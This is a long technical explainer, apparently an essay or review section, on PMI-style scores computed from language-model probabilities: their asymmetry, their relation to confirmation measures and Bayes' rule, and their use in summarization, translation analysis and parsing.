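Du and colleagues call the result, a half-PMI, the persuasion score of x. Its average over many x is a mutual information, which they call the susceptibility score of the question. They describe half-PMI as non-standard and say the standard references omit it, but Bezzi traces the formula to Fano's 1961 book, and neuroscientists call it specific surprise. Du and colleagues warn in their appendix that half-PMI is not the same as the fall in entropy.

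An earlier study measured what a model knows by comparing the entropy of its answers before and after telling it the fact. But if a false statement moves a model from 90% on the right capital city to 90% on a wrong one, the entropy may not change at all, while the half-PMI is large.

The experiment covered 122 kinds of fact about people, places and things from the YAGO database. For each kind, such as capitals, the researchers took 50 real names and 50 that GPT-4 had invented. They wrote 600 short contexts, some plain ("The capital of ... is ..."), some assertive (with "definitely") and some negated. They put these before open and yes-or-no questions and gave the resulting prompts to six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

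Contexts that mentioned the name in the question had higher persuasion scores than those that did not. The difference was significant for 95–100% of the open questions and 83–100% of the yes-or-no questions, depending on the model. Adding "definitely" raised the scores mainly on yes-or-no questions. Negation significantly changed the scores for most questions, raising some and lowering others.

Du and colleagues tested the measure by checking whether scores were higher when the 6.9-billion-parameter model adopted the context's answer than when it kept its own. This held for only 59% of the open questions and 34% of the yes-or-no questions. They suspect that biases toward particular words, such as a link between "not" in the context and the answer "No", affect the yes-or-no results. A weak match is not surprising, because a context can change the probabilities a lot without changing the most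 probable answer.

The same model was significantly less susceptible to context about real names than about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. Susceptibility also fell as the name and the answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The smallest model showed no significant difference between real and invented names.

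The main technical weakness of these scores is that they used only the first token of the answer, because summing over all possible answers is impractical. Two answers that start with the same token, such as "New York" and "New Delhi", may therefore look identical. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) raised this objection and introduced a "coherent persuasion" score, which collects one list of answers without the context and one with it, and averages the divergence between them. In principle, one can easily estimate half-PMI for full sentences by sampling many y from the model after the conditioned prompt and averaging their PMI scores. Du and colleagues considered sampling full outputs but found that it took too much computation.

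More fundamentally, the KL divergence doesn't show which answer a context made more likely. If two answers are equally likely, a context that raises one of them to 0.9 and a context that lowers it to 0.1 both have a divergence of 0.53 bits. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a targeted persuasion score. The user names a target answer, and the score is the distance from the model's baseline distribution to the target minus the distance after x. The distance is the least probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, with each move multiplied by a weight for that pair of answers. For film ratings from 0 to 9, a move from 8 to 9 can have a smaller weight than a move from 2 to 9.

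They used it to test the effect of one negative film review among nine positive ones. With Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, the negative review had more influence when it came first or last than when it was in the middle. The models' actual ratings did not show this pattern. The method works only with a finite set of answers, and in these experiments it still relied on the next token.

If every wrong answer is equally wrong, the targeted score reduces to p(y | x) − p(y), the change in the target's probability. In the train example, the score for "late" would be +0.4. PMI also shows whether the target became more or less likely, but it uses the ratio of the two probabilities instead of their difference.

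### Evidence and hypotheses

Philosophers have long argued about whether to use the difference or the ratio when they measure how strongly a piece of evidence e supports a hypothesis h. They generally agree that e supports h if p(h | e) is greater than p(h). The disagreement is about the amount of support, and *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence* (2000) gives three common measures:

difference = p(h | e) − p(h)

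log ratio = log [ p(h | e) / p(h) ]

log-likelihood ratio = log [ p(e | h) / p(e | not h) ]

The log ratio is PMI with e as x and h as y. *Confirmation Measures and Transmitted Information*, a post on the blog The Informational Turn, finds it in John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), decades before Fano, and in later philosophical work on the transmission of information. *Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* (2017) credits the difference measure to Rudolf Carnap.

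Perhaps the best argument for the log ratio is a proof that nothing else will do. Milne (1996), in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*, sets out five conditions for a measure of support. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. It is positive when e raises the probability of h, negative when e lowers it, and zero when e makes no difference.
2. It depends only on the probabilities of e, h and their combinations.
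3. Evidence gives more support, or at least no less, if h makes it more probable or if it was less expected to begin with.
4. The support from two pieces of evidence depends on the support from one and the further support from the other, and the two parts cancel if the total is zero.
5. If two hypotheses make e equally probable, e supports them equally.

Up to the choice of unit, only the log ratio meets all five conditions. It meets condition 4 because of the chain rule for PMI, and condition 5 because it also equals log [ p(e | h) / p(e) ], which does not contain the prior probability of h. The other two measures depend on that prior, so they fail condition 5.

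The proof therefore doesn't settle which measure to use, because anyone who prefers another one can reject condition 5. One reason to reject it is that drawing a red card supports "the card is a heart" and "the card is a heart and it will rain tomorrow" equally, by 1 bit, because both hypotheses make a red card certain. Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, also showed that a slight variation of Milne's argument singles out the log-likelihood ratio instead.

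The main objection to the log ratio is that it is symmetric, so e supports h exactly as much as h supports e. Support does not seem to be symmetric. Someone who sees that a card is the queen of hearts can be certain it is red, but someone who sees only that it is red should still think it is probably not the queen of hearts. The table compares the measures and adds one from *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, which is the share of the distance to certainty that the evidence covers.

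| Measure | Queen of hearts as evidence for red | Red as evidence for queen of hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio (PMI) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | infinite | 1.03 bits |
| Share of distance to certainty | 1 | 0.02 |

Only the log ratio is the same in both columns.

Part of the reply is that some symmetry is unavoidable. *On the Symmetry of Evidential Support* (Molnar, 2026) gives seven proofs that e is evidence for h if and only if h is evidence for e. All the measures in the table are positive in both columns, so the objection is only about the amount of support.

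The log ratio measures how much surprisal the evidence removes, not how much is left. "The card is red" has 1 bit of surprisal, and seeing the queen of hearts removes all of it. "The card is the queen of hearts" has 5.7 bits, and seeing a red card removes one of them, leaving 4.7. The evidence removes the same amount in both cases, and people notice the difference in what remains. A ratio also captures changes that a difference misses. *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* quotes the view that a rise from a "ridiculously small value to a noticeable one" is a big change, even if the difference between the two probabilities is tiny.

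This is a good argument for using PMI to measure how much x changes the probability of y, but not for using it to measure how close x comes to proving y. Anyone who needs the second measure can also report the surprisal of y after x, which the procedure already computes.

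## Is the score the same in both directions, as true mutual information must be?

The score usually differs between the two directions. PMI is symmetric when all its probabilities come from one joint distribution, but a language model computes p(y | x), p(y), p(x | y) and p(x) in four separate runs, and nothing in its training makes them consistent with one another.

### Why the two scores differ

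With an empty baseline prompt, the scores in the two directions are

forward score = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

reverse score = log p(x | y) − log p(x)

For the reverse score, the model reads y first and x after it. Subtracting and rearranging gives

forward − reverse = [ log p(x) + log p(y | x) ] − [ log p(y) + log p(x | y) ]

The bracketed terms are the log-probabilities of two texts, one with x before y and one with y before x, so the gap between the scores measures how much more probable one order is than the other.

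Writers do prefer some orders to others. In the football example, x (the flooded pitch) has a surprisal of 30 nats and y (the postponed match) has 22.5 nats after x, for a total of 52.5 nats. If y comes first, it has its baseline surprisal of 28.8 nats and x has 25.1 nats after it, for a total of 53.9 nats. The forward score is 6.3 nats and the reverse score is 4.9 nats. The gap of 1.4 nats means that the chronological order is about four times as probable as the reverse.

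A difference between p(y | x) and p(x | y) is normal and does not by itself make the scores asymmetric. *LEDOM* (2025), which introduces a language model that reads text from right to left, explains this for prompts and responses. If responses are longer or more varied than prompts, a response is harder to predict from its prompt than a prompt is from its response. But if all the probabilities come from a single joint distribution, responses are also harder to predict on their own, by the same amount, so the score is the same in both directions.

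One way to deal with the asymmetry is to add the two scores. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) measures how strongly two words in a sentence depend on each other by hiding one from a model and seeing how the probability of the other changes. The paper sums the scores for the two directions, and its overall results were very similar when it used only one direction or the larger score. Unlike swapping two statements, hiding a word doesn't change the order of the text.

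### Franke's objection

Michael Franke argues in a blog post, *Pointwise mutual information scoring has nothing to do with pointwise mutual information*, that the name "PMI" is wrong for this score. He discusses multiple-choice tests, but the argument applies to any score that computes its baseline, p(y), from an empty prompt. The definition of PMI requires y to be the same event in both terms of log p(y | x) − log p(y). In this score, y is the event that y comes after x in the first term and the event that y opens a text in the second.

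His example is the text "it is". With invented numbers, suppose that:

- A text opens with "it" with a probability of 0.01 and with "is" with a probability of 0.001.
- After an opening "it", the next word is "is" with a probability of 0.2. After an opening "is", the next word is "it" with a probability of 0.05.
- Averaged over all possible opening words, the second word is "is" with a probability of 0.02.

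| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "is" given "it" | log₂(0.2 / 0.001) | 7.64 |
| Score of "it" given "is" | log₂(0.05 / 0.01) | 2.32 |
| PMI of "it" as first word and "is" as second word | log₂(0.2 / 0.02) | 3.32 |

The PMI in the last row is symmetric. By Bayes' rule, if the second word is "is", the first word was "it" with a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.02 = 0.1, and log₂(0.1 / 0.01) is again 3.32. The 0.05 in the middle row is instead the probability of "it" following "is", as in a question. As Franke points out, the notation p(x | y) can mean either probability.

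The score of 7.64 bits cannot be a PMI, because the word "it" has a baseline surprisal of only 6.64 bits and a PMI cannot exceed the surprisal of either outcome.

A right-to-left model gives backward probabilities directly, and studies of speech often train one on reversed text. *Back to the Future* (2025) argues, however, that a principled comparison needs a single model for all the probabilities.

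According to Franke, the denominator should be the probability that y occurs after a text with as many tokens as x, which could be estimated by averaging p(y | x′) over many sampled texts x′. He adds that the two events in the formula have a PMI of zero, because they happen in separate runs of the model and so are independent. That is correct but matters less, since nobody uses the score to find out whether one run affects another.

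Franke considers the name "pointwise relative entropy", because the score compares two distributions as the KL divergence does, but he finds it uncommon and possibly confusing and prefers "surprisal reduction". He argues that the choice of name matters because it leads people to assume properties the score lacks. His example is *Surface Form Competition*, a widely cited 2021 paper on multiple-choice scoring, which suggests that the score is symmetric.

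The arithmetic supports him. Even a perfect model of written English would give 7.64 bits in one direction and 2.32 in the other if "it is" and "is it" really had these frequencies.

The probability a language model gives an answer can depend on the answer's position in the text, even when position should not matter. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times within one text, so that each answer depended on the earlier ones. The model's own answers add no new evidence, so the average probability of an option should be the same at every position. Instead, it drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five answers from independent runs into the prompt removed most of the drift.

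How much this affects a PMI score depends on the template. In the peer-review study by Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, y was the second reviewer's judgment in both runs and followed the same kind of text, which removes most of the difference in position. The baseline still isn't the average over everything that could have replaced x, so the score is closer to a PMI but not necessarily symmetric.

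### Bayesian mutual information

Another response is to drop the requirement of a joint distribution and treat the model as an agent whose beliefs may be wrong or inconsistent. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, did this to measure how much the internal representations of a language model reveal about grammar. Their agent has a belief about y alone, q(y), and a belief about y given x, q(y | x), and it updates both as it sees data. The true distribution is p. In the notation used here, their Bayesian mutual information is

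I(X → Y) = Σ p(x, y) [ log q(y | x) − log q(y) ]

The term in square brackets is the PMI score, and the weights are the true frequencies of the pairs. The sum is the average surprisal of y under q(y) minus its average surprisal under q(y | x). Bayesian mutual information is therefore a difference between two cross-entropies, rather than between two entropies as in ordinary mutual information. The notation includes an arrow because the value can depend on the direction.

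A trained language model is an agent that has stopped learning. Its score for a single pair is Franke's surprisal reduction, so the two sides agree about what the number is. What the agent view adds is an exact relation between the average score and the true mutual information:

I(X → Y) = I(X; Y) + KL( p(y) ‖ q(y) ) − average of KL( p(y | x) ‖ q(y | x) )

Here KL(p ‖ q) is the average extra surprisal from using q when the truth is p. Errors in the conditional beliefs lower the average score, and errors in the baseline raise it. In the train example, the wrong baseline raised the average from the true 0.27 bits to 0.32.

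Pimentel and Cotterell prove that the average score cannot exceed the true mutual information if the baseline is at least as accurate as the average of the agent's conditional beliefs. An empty baseline could easily fail this condition when y is a sentence that rarely opens a document.

### When Bayesian mutual information is symmetric

Pimentel and Cotterell's theorem is that I(X → Y) equals I(Y → X) for every true distribution p if and only if the agent's beliefs obey Bayes' rule. This means that for every x and y,

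q(y | x) / q(y) = q(x | y) / q(x)

The proof has two short parts:

1. Suppose the beliefs obey Bayes' rule. Then every pair has the same PMI score in both directions. The two averages use the same weights, p(x, y), so they are equal.
2. Suppose the two averages are equal for every p. Choose a p that gives all its probability to a single pair. Each average then has only one term, so this pair must have the same score in both directions. Any pair can play this role, so Bayes' rule holds for all of them.

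The condition "for every true distribution" is necessary because, on a single dataset, the forward score may be higher than the backward score for some pairs and lower for others, and the averages may agree by accident. But one pair with unequal scores is enough to show that the beliefs violate Bayes' rule.

### Negative averages and helpful processing

True mutual information is never negative, but Bayesian mutual information can be. Pimentel and Cotterell illustrate this with two independent variables and an agent that wrongly expects them to match. Suppose Ana and Ben each draw a card from their own shuffled pack. Their suits are independent, so the true mutual information is zero. The agent starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of Ben's suits. When it learns Ana's suit, it raises the probability that Ben has the same suit to 0.4 and lowers the probability of each other suit to 0.2.

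The score is log₂(0.4 / 0.25) = 0.68 bits when the suits match and log₂(0.2 / 0.25) = −0.32 bits when they don't. The suits really match a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.25 × 0.68 − 0.75 × 0.32 = −0.07 bits, and knowing Ana's suit makes the agent's predictions worse. If we use the agent's own beliefs as weights, with matches 40% of the time, the average becomes +0.08 bits, so the agent wrongly expects to gain information.

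The agent could hold the same beliefs about Ana's suit given Ben's as it holds about Ben's suit given Ana's. Its scores would then be symmetric but still wrong, so symmetry is no evidence that they are accurate.

Negative values also occurred in the experiments, which trained small classifiers to predict grammatical labels from a growing number of examples. With little English training data, classifiers using representations from BERT and related language models predicted grammatical relations worse than a baseline that ignored the words, because they had fitted accidental features of the few examples. FastText, a simpler set of word representations, gave positive values even with this little data.

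Bayesian mutual information also violates the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no processing of x can increase the information it carries about y. The paper's counterexample is a count with an unknown average. For example, x might be the number of visitors to a museum today, and y whether the guards call the day busy, which depends on how far the number is above the museum's average. An agent that doesn't know the average can predict little from "340 visitors", but it can predict y much better if someone subtracts the average and says "60 more than usual". Under the true distribution, which includes the average, both versions carry the same information.

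The inequality fails because an agent with limited knowledge may be unable to use everything that x contains. Some researchers define information relative to a family of models for the same reason. Wording x more clearly, or writing out a calculation in full, can therefore raise a PMI score without adding any information in Shannon's sense.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used short invented conversations to test how closely language models obey Bayes' rule. In one of them, the speaker has been discussing literature (the shared context z), says "I prefer reading social observers" (x), and names a favourite author, either William Shakespeare (y₁) or Jane Austen (y₂). The words "My favourite author is" come directly before the name whether or not x is included, so the name plays the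 same role in both runs.

For each pair of names, they computed an observed update, which is how much x shifts the odds between the names:

observed = log [ p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x) ] − log [ p(y₁) / p(y₂) ]

They compared it with the update that Bayes' rule requires, which comes from running the conversation the other way, with the name first and the preference after it:

expected = log [ p(x | y₁) / p(x | y₂) ]

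All these probabilities are also conditional on z. Both updates are differences between PMI scores. Regrouping the observed update gives the forward score of y₁ minus the forward score of y₂:

observed = [ log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₁) ] − [ log p(y₂ | x) − log p(y₂) ]

Adding and subtracting log p(x) in the expected update gives the reverse score of y₁ minus the reverse score of y₂:

expected = [ log p(x | y₁) − log p(x) ] − [ log p(x | y₂) − log p(x) ]

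If the scores are symmetric, the two updates are equal. This test is weaker than a test of full symmetry, because anything that shifts both names' scores by the same amount cancels out, but it does not require log p(x).

GPT-4o wrote the material, with at least five options, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories for each of ten categories. Imran and colleagues ran the resulting 6,460 cases on base models (those not further trained as chat assistants) from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the observed and the expected updates. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each family.

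| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

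The coefficient rose with model size in every family, apart from the two largest GPT-2 models. Across all models, it had a correlation of 0.906 with the log of the parameter count. The forward and reverse scores therefore clearly agree more than chance, and more so in larger models. They are still far from interchangeable, since even for the best model the updates pointed in opposite directions in about a quarter of cases.

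The slope is the average change in the observed update for each unit of expected update. It would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian, and no model reached 0.5. Noise lowers any regression slope, but correcting for this by dividing each slope by its correlation still gives only 0.50 to 0.74. Imran and colleagues do not know why the models update too little. They found that the slope was lower where the evidence was less probable, and they suspect the models update too little because the evidence phrases were much less probable than the names.

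Their results differ from those of Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, who found in 2023 that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. One explanation was the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Imran and colleagues think the cause was the measure, because an error-based measure can penalise models for being more confident. A correlation, however, ignores the size of the updates, so a model whose updates were always a third as large as they should be would get a coefficient of 1.

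### Tests of coherence in 2026

Newer models still have this problem. The 2026 tests mostly check whether a model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced them all. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from a model's stated probabilities. In one case, a model gave 0.40 and 0.38 to two neighbouring ranges of outcomes and 0.82 to the combined range, which should have had probability 0.78.

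The most relevant result for PMI scores comes from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, with ten scenarios for each of three basic rules of probability. When each question went into a separate conversation, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in one conversation, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. PMI scoring resembles the separate conversations, because each probability comes from a separate run with no access to the others.

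Filbry and colleagues also tested how well models update on evidence. In one task, a model had to identify a fictional protein from a series of measurements, with all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Models without reasoning drifted from the correct answer after a few measurements. With reasoning, the newer models were close to exact on the simple version of the task. Reasoning cannot improve an ordinary PMI score in the same way, because the score uses the probability of a fixed y directly after the prompt, so the model cannot reason first.

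Even for a yes-or-no question, the consistency of a model's probabilities depends on how they are obtained. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a particular label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. When the probabilities came from the model's first output token, the sum was off by 0.29 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both a statement and its negation. When the model stated its probabilities in words, the sum was off by 0.12 on average. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, it was off by 0.06. PMI scores use token probabilities, which were the least consistent of the three.

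In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that larger base models can do worse than smaller ones. One of their tests requires a model that accepts "A golden retriever is a dog" to also accept "A golden retriever is a mammal". They rescaled the token probabilities to allow for the number of plausible continuations and counted how often a model met the requirement better than chance. The share fell from 80% for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 to 45% for the 12-billion-parameter version, and it also fell as models got larger in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

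The two tests concern different things, so this result can be consistent with what Imran and colleagues found, even though it looks like the opposite. Bayes' rule relates the probabilities of texts to each other, while the golden retriever test relates a text's probability to a statement's truth. A good model of text may well favour "dog" because people write it more often. Richardson and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

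Coherence can also decline within a single text. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to three models of 20 to 70 billion parameters as they played games against opponents with hidden strategies or cards. The study estimated the models' beliefs both by asking for them and by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The coefficient for the internal beliefs was much higher at first, but by the tenth round of a repeated two-player game it had fallen to less than half its initial value. The slope for Llama 3.1 70B started near 1 and then dropped. If PMI scores behave the same way, the gap between the two directions could be larger after a long shared context.

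Violating Bayes' rule does not always make a model less useful. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of having a model update its probabilities on evidence. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned shortcut and often gave better results on the tasks. Exact updating only helps if the input probabilities are good. For the same reason, forward and reverse scores can agree closely and still be wrong.

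### Reporting both directions

Anyone who presents a score as PMI should compute it in both directions and report the gap. This takes two more log-probabilities, log p(x | y) and log p(x). In the football example, the forward score is 6.3 nats, the reverse score is 4.9 and the gap is 1.4. The average, 5.6, is a reasonable single figure for the strength of the association, although averaging hides the asymmetry without correcting it.

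A few details affect the comparison:

- Use total scores. Per-token scores differ between directions even if the totals are equal, because x and y rarely have the same length. A total of 6.3 nats is 0.70 nats per token for the nine tokens of y and 0.63 for the ten tokens of x.
- Use the same template in both directions, and choose one in which either order sounds natural. A heading that announces a list of separate facts, for example, may reduce the effect of chronological order.
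- For a set of pairs, report the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, as well as the average gap. Positive and negative gaps cancel in a plain average.
- Compare the forward score with the baseline surprisal of x. If the score is higher, as in the "it is" example, no joint distribution could have produced these numbers.

If the gap between the two directions is small compared with the scores, it is reasonable to call them estimates of PMI. If the gap is large, the forward score still measures how much x helps the model predict y in that order, but "surprisal reduction" is a better name for it. Some questions need only the forward score, such as whether an early step in a calculation makes a later one more predictable.

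## Does a high score show that two sentences are related in meaning?

A high PMI score alone doesn't show that two sentences are related in meaning, only that x made the exact words of y easier for the model to predict. Shared meaning can do that, but so can a shared topic, similar vocabulary or style, or repetition. A sentence that contradicts x usually shares most of these features with it, so it can also score high.

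### A statement, its negation and a change of subject

Let x be "The city library will close for repairs in March." The table gives three candidates for y. The first follows from x, the second contradicts it, and the third is about the library but is unrelated to the closure. The numbers are invented and are in nats, and the baseline prompt is empty.

| y | Baseline surprisal | Surprisal after x | Score |
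|---|---|---|---|
| The library will be shut in March. | 25.9 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| The library will not be shut in March. | 28.9 | 16.6 | 12.3 |
| The library lends out musical instruments. | 27.9 | 20.4 | 7.5 |

All three scores are high. The sentence about musical instruments becomes about 1,800 times more probable after x, a score of 7.5 nats. The words "The library" contribute 7.1 of those nats because x has just mentioned a library, and they contribute the same amount to the other two sentences. The first sentence gains another 4.5 nats from "shut" and "March" and 2.3 from its remaining tokens.

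The negation gains all of this as well. Its only extra word is "not", which x makes less likely, and this lowers its score by 1.6 nats. So the contradiction scores almost as high as the statement, and far higher than a sentence that is compatible with x. This is right in one sense, because a claim and its denial are about the same fact, but you can't tell from the score which of the two x supports. Real text can make the problem worse, since people often deny things that have just come up.

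### Choosing sentences for a summary

An early application took high scores as a sign of importance. Padmakumar and He (2021), in *Unsupervised Extractive Summarization using Pointwise Mutual Information*, reasoned that a good summary sentence helps a reader infer the rest of the document, while a redundant one adds little to the sentences already chosen. They expressed this as two sums:

relevance = sum of PMI(s, d) over every summary sentence s and document sentence d

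redundancy = sum of PMI(s, s′) over every pair of summary sentences

The program builds a summary one sentence at a time, always adding the sentence that most increases relevance minus redundancy. It computes scores with GPT-2 large, trained further on pairs of sentences from the same kind of document. Because a model's scores can differ depending on which sentence comes first, the program always puts the summary sentence first when computing relevance.

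The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 100. It compares PMI with two simple alternatives. One takes the opening sentences, and the other runs the same program with word overlap (tf-idf) in place of PMI. The last column shows the score a program can reach if it picks sentences by looking at the reference summary.

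| Texts | Opening sentences | Word overlap | PMI | Using the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 39.7 | 34.2 | 36.7 | 53.5 |
| XSum news | 19.5 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 31.9 |
| Reddit personal stories | 26.5 | 24.1 | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| Reddit TIFU stories | 15.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 35.0 |
| PubMed medical articles | 37.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 54.9 |

PMI beat word overlap on all five sets, by 4 points on one set of personal stories and by 0.3 on the medical articles. Padmakumar and He attribute the larger gain to the way one event in a story leads to another without the sentences sharing many words. The results are modest evidence that PMI measures more than shared vocabulary, but ROUGE is a poor test of this because it also counts shared words.

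They also assumed that contradicting sentences would get negative scores, which would keep them out of the summary. The library example shows why the scores may not be negative. The assumption probably did little harm here, because the sentences of one article rarely contradict each other.

### Words that depend on earlier text

The score can also point to individual words that depend on something earlier. The translation study described above, *When Does Translation Require Context?*, calls its conditional PMI score pointwise cross-mutual information. Besides formality, verb forms and gendered pronouns, the high-scoring words revealed two other patterns:

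- Lexical cohesion: a translator who has chosen one rendering of a name or term should keep using it. After a Chinese translation has spelled the name "Avelile" one way, the next mention has to match.
- Ellipsis: a speaker who has just talked about people who "know" something can end with "I don't" in English. Turkish has no natural equivalent, so the translator has to repeat the verb and needs the previous sentence to know which one.

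The researchers then wrote rules to find all five patterns automatically. In translations of 43 talks into 14 languages, words that matched a rule had higher scores on average than words that did not. Native speakers of eight languages checked samples of the matches and found that 88–100% were correct for every pattern except ellipsis, where 26–78% were correct.

The score worked well here as a search tool. It narrowed a large body of text to a few words worth reading, and people decided what those words had in common. Repetition can mislead in other studies, but it was part of what this study was looking for, because lexical cohesion is a form of repetition.

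Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, asked what each earlier token adds to a prediction. Their method has four steps:

1. Predict the next token from up to 1,023 preceding tokens.
2. Predict it again from only the nearest few.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the two predictions. This is the half-PMI of the missing tokens, with the nearby tokens as shared context.
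4. Lengthen the short context by one token at a time. The importance of each new token is the amount by which it reduces the divergence.

They chose the divergence over the surprisal of the actual next token because a text usually has many plausible continuations. In one example from a Harry Potter novel, an owl swoops through a dining-room window and a guest is "mortally afraid of birds". The divergence for "birds" drops sharply once the context is long enough to include "owl" and "swoop".

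One experiment used two GPT-2 models and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on eight English documents totaling 20,672 tokens. For most types of word, 16 to 64 tokens of context gave nearly all the benefit. Names were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but they kept getting easier as the context grew, and at 162 tokens they became easier to predict than common nouns. This is probably because a name is almost unpredictable until the text has used it once, after which the model can copy it. These models are old and have short contexts by current standards, so the lengths may no longer hold.

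A token's importance also depends on what comes after it, since it scores highly only if it adds something that the later, nearer tokens do not provide. If a passage mentions an owl twice, the first mention may get almost no credit.

### Word association and repetition

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, directly compared possible reasons for a high score. Using a 125-million-parameter model on news, conversations and other English text, they removed one earlier word's contribution from the model's final calculation and measured how far the log-probability of the next word fell. They kept the most influential earlier word for each of about 163,000 predictions.

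They then tested which features of a word pair best explained the size of the effect. Ordinary PMI from word counts, such as that between "wedding" and "groom", explained the most. It improved the log-likelihood of their statistical model by 6,151 for adjacent words and by a further 3,195 for words in the same document. A direct grammatical link added 1,982. Coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, added only 26.

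A second test looked at expressions that refer back to an earlier mention. For singular proper nouns, the most influential earlier word was part of an earlier mention 61% of the time, and 69% of these nouns repeated an earlier mention's main word. For personal pronouns, the figure was 27%, which is worse than the 37% from picking the most recent pronoun. The link between "Maria" and a later "Maria" is therefore clearer than the link between "Maria" and "she", which often does not show up even though both words refer to the same person. Larger models may well handle pronouns better, but the test shows how much of the effect can come from association and copying.

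### Grammatical links

If a high score reflected how a sentence fits together, then word pairs with high scores should be the ones that grammar connects, such as a verb and its subject. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* tested this with masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Its contextual PMI is the conditional PMI of two words given the rest of the sentence. To compute it for a and b:

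1. Hide a and record the probability that the model gives to a in that position.
2. Hide both a and b and record the probability of a again.
3. Subtract the second log-probability from the first.

In "That theory is realistic", the model predicts "realistic" twice, once with "theory" visible and once with it hidden. The context matters because the same two words can be linked in one sentence and not in another, but ordinary PMI gives them the same value in both. For example, "crows" is the subject of "retreated" in "I see that the crows retreated", but not in "The mongoose pursued by crows retreated".

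The researchers scored every pair of words in 1,700 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. For each sentence, they drew the tree of links with the highest total score and compared it with a tree based on linguists' annotations.

| Method | Share of links that match |
|---|---|
| Random links | 0.22 |
| Linking each word to the next | 0.49 |
| PMI without sentence context (Word2Vec) | 0.39 |
| Contextual PMI, BERT large | 0.47 |
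| Contextual PMI, DistilBERT | 0.48 |
| Contextual PMI, XLNet large | 0.41 |

Contextual PMI found grammatical links between words at a rate well above chance, and with most models it did better than PMI without context. No model beat the trivial method of linking adjacent words, and much of the models' success came from adjacent words. BERT large found 81% of the grammatical links between adjacent words and 13% of those between words further apart.

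The meanings of particular words may obscure the grammar. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in place of words, but the match with grammatical links did not improve. Models trained to recover grammatical structure did no better. Different models also had only 25–48% of their links in common. A high score between two words is therefore reasonable evidence that they tend to occur together in that context, but poor evidence that they are grammatically related.

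### Entailment

Entailment is a stricter test of meaning than topic, because y has to be true whenever x is. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) argues that sentence probabilities contain this information in principle. The argument assumes that people avoid saying what they have already implied. Someone who writes "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat". So x entails y if y is as redundant after x as it would be after itself. The test is approximately

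E(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | y)

and a value near zero indicates entailment. Adding and subtracting log p(y) shows that E is a difference between two PMI scores, the score of y after x minus the score of y after itself.

The theory needs a perfect language model. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text for four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences, so it would work only for very short ones. Merrill, Wu and colleagues therefore ran the test with neural models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, on four large sets of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment.

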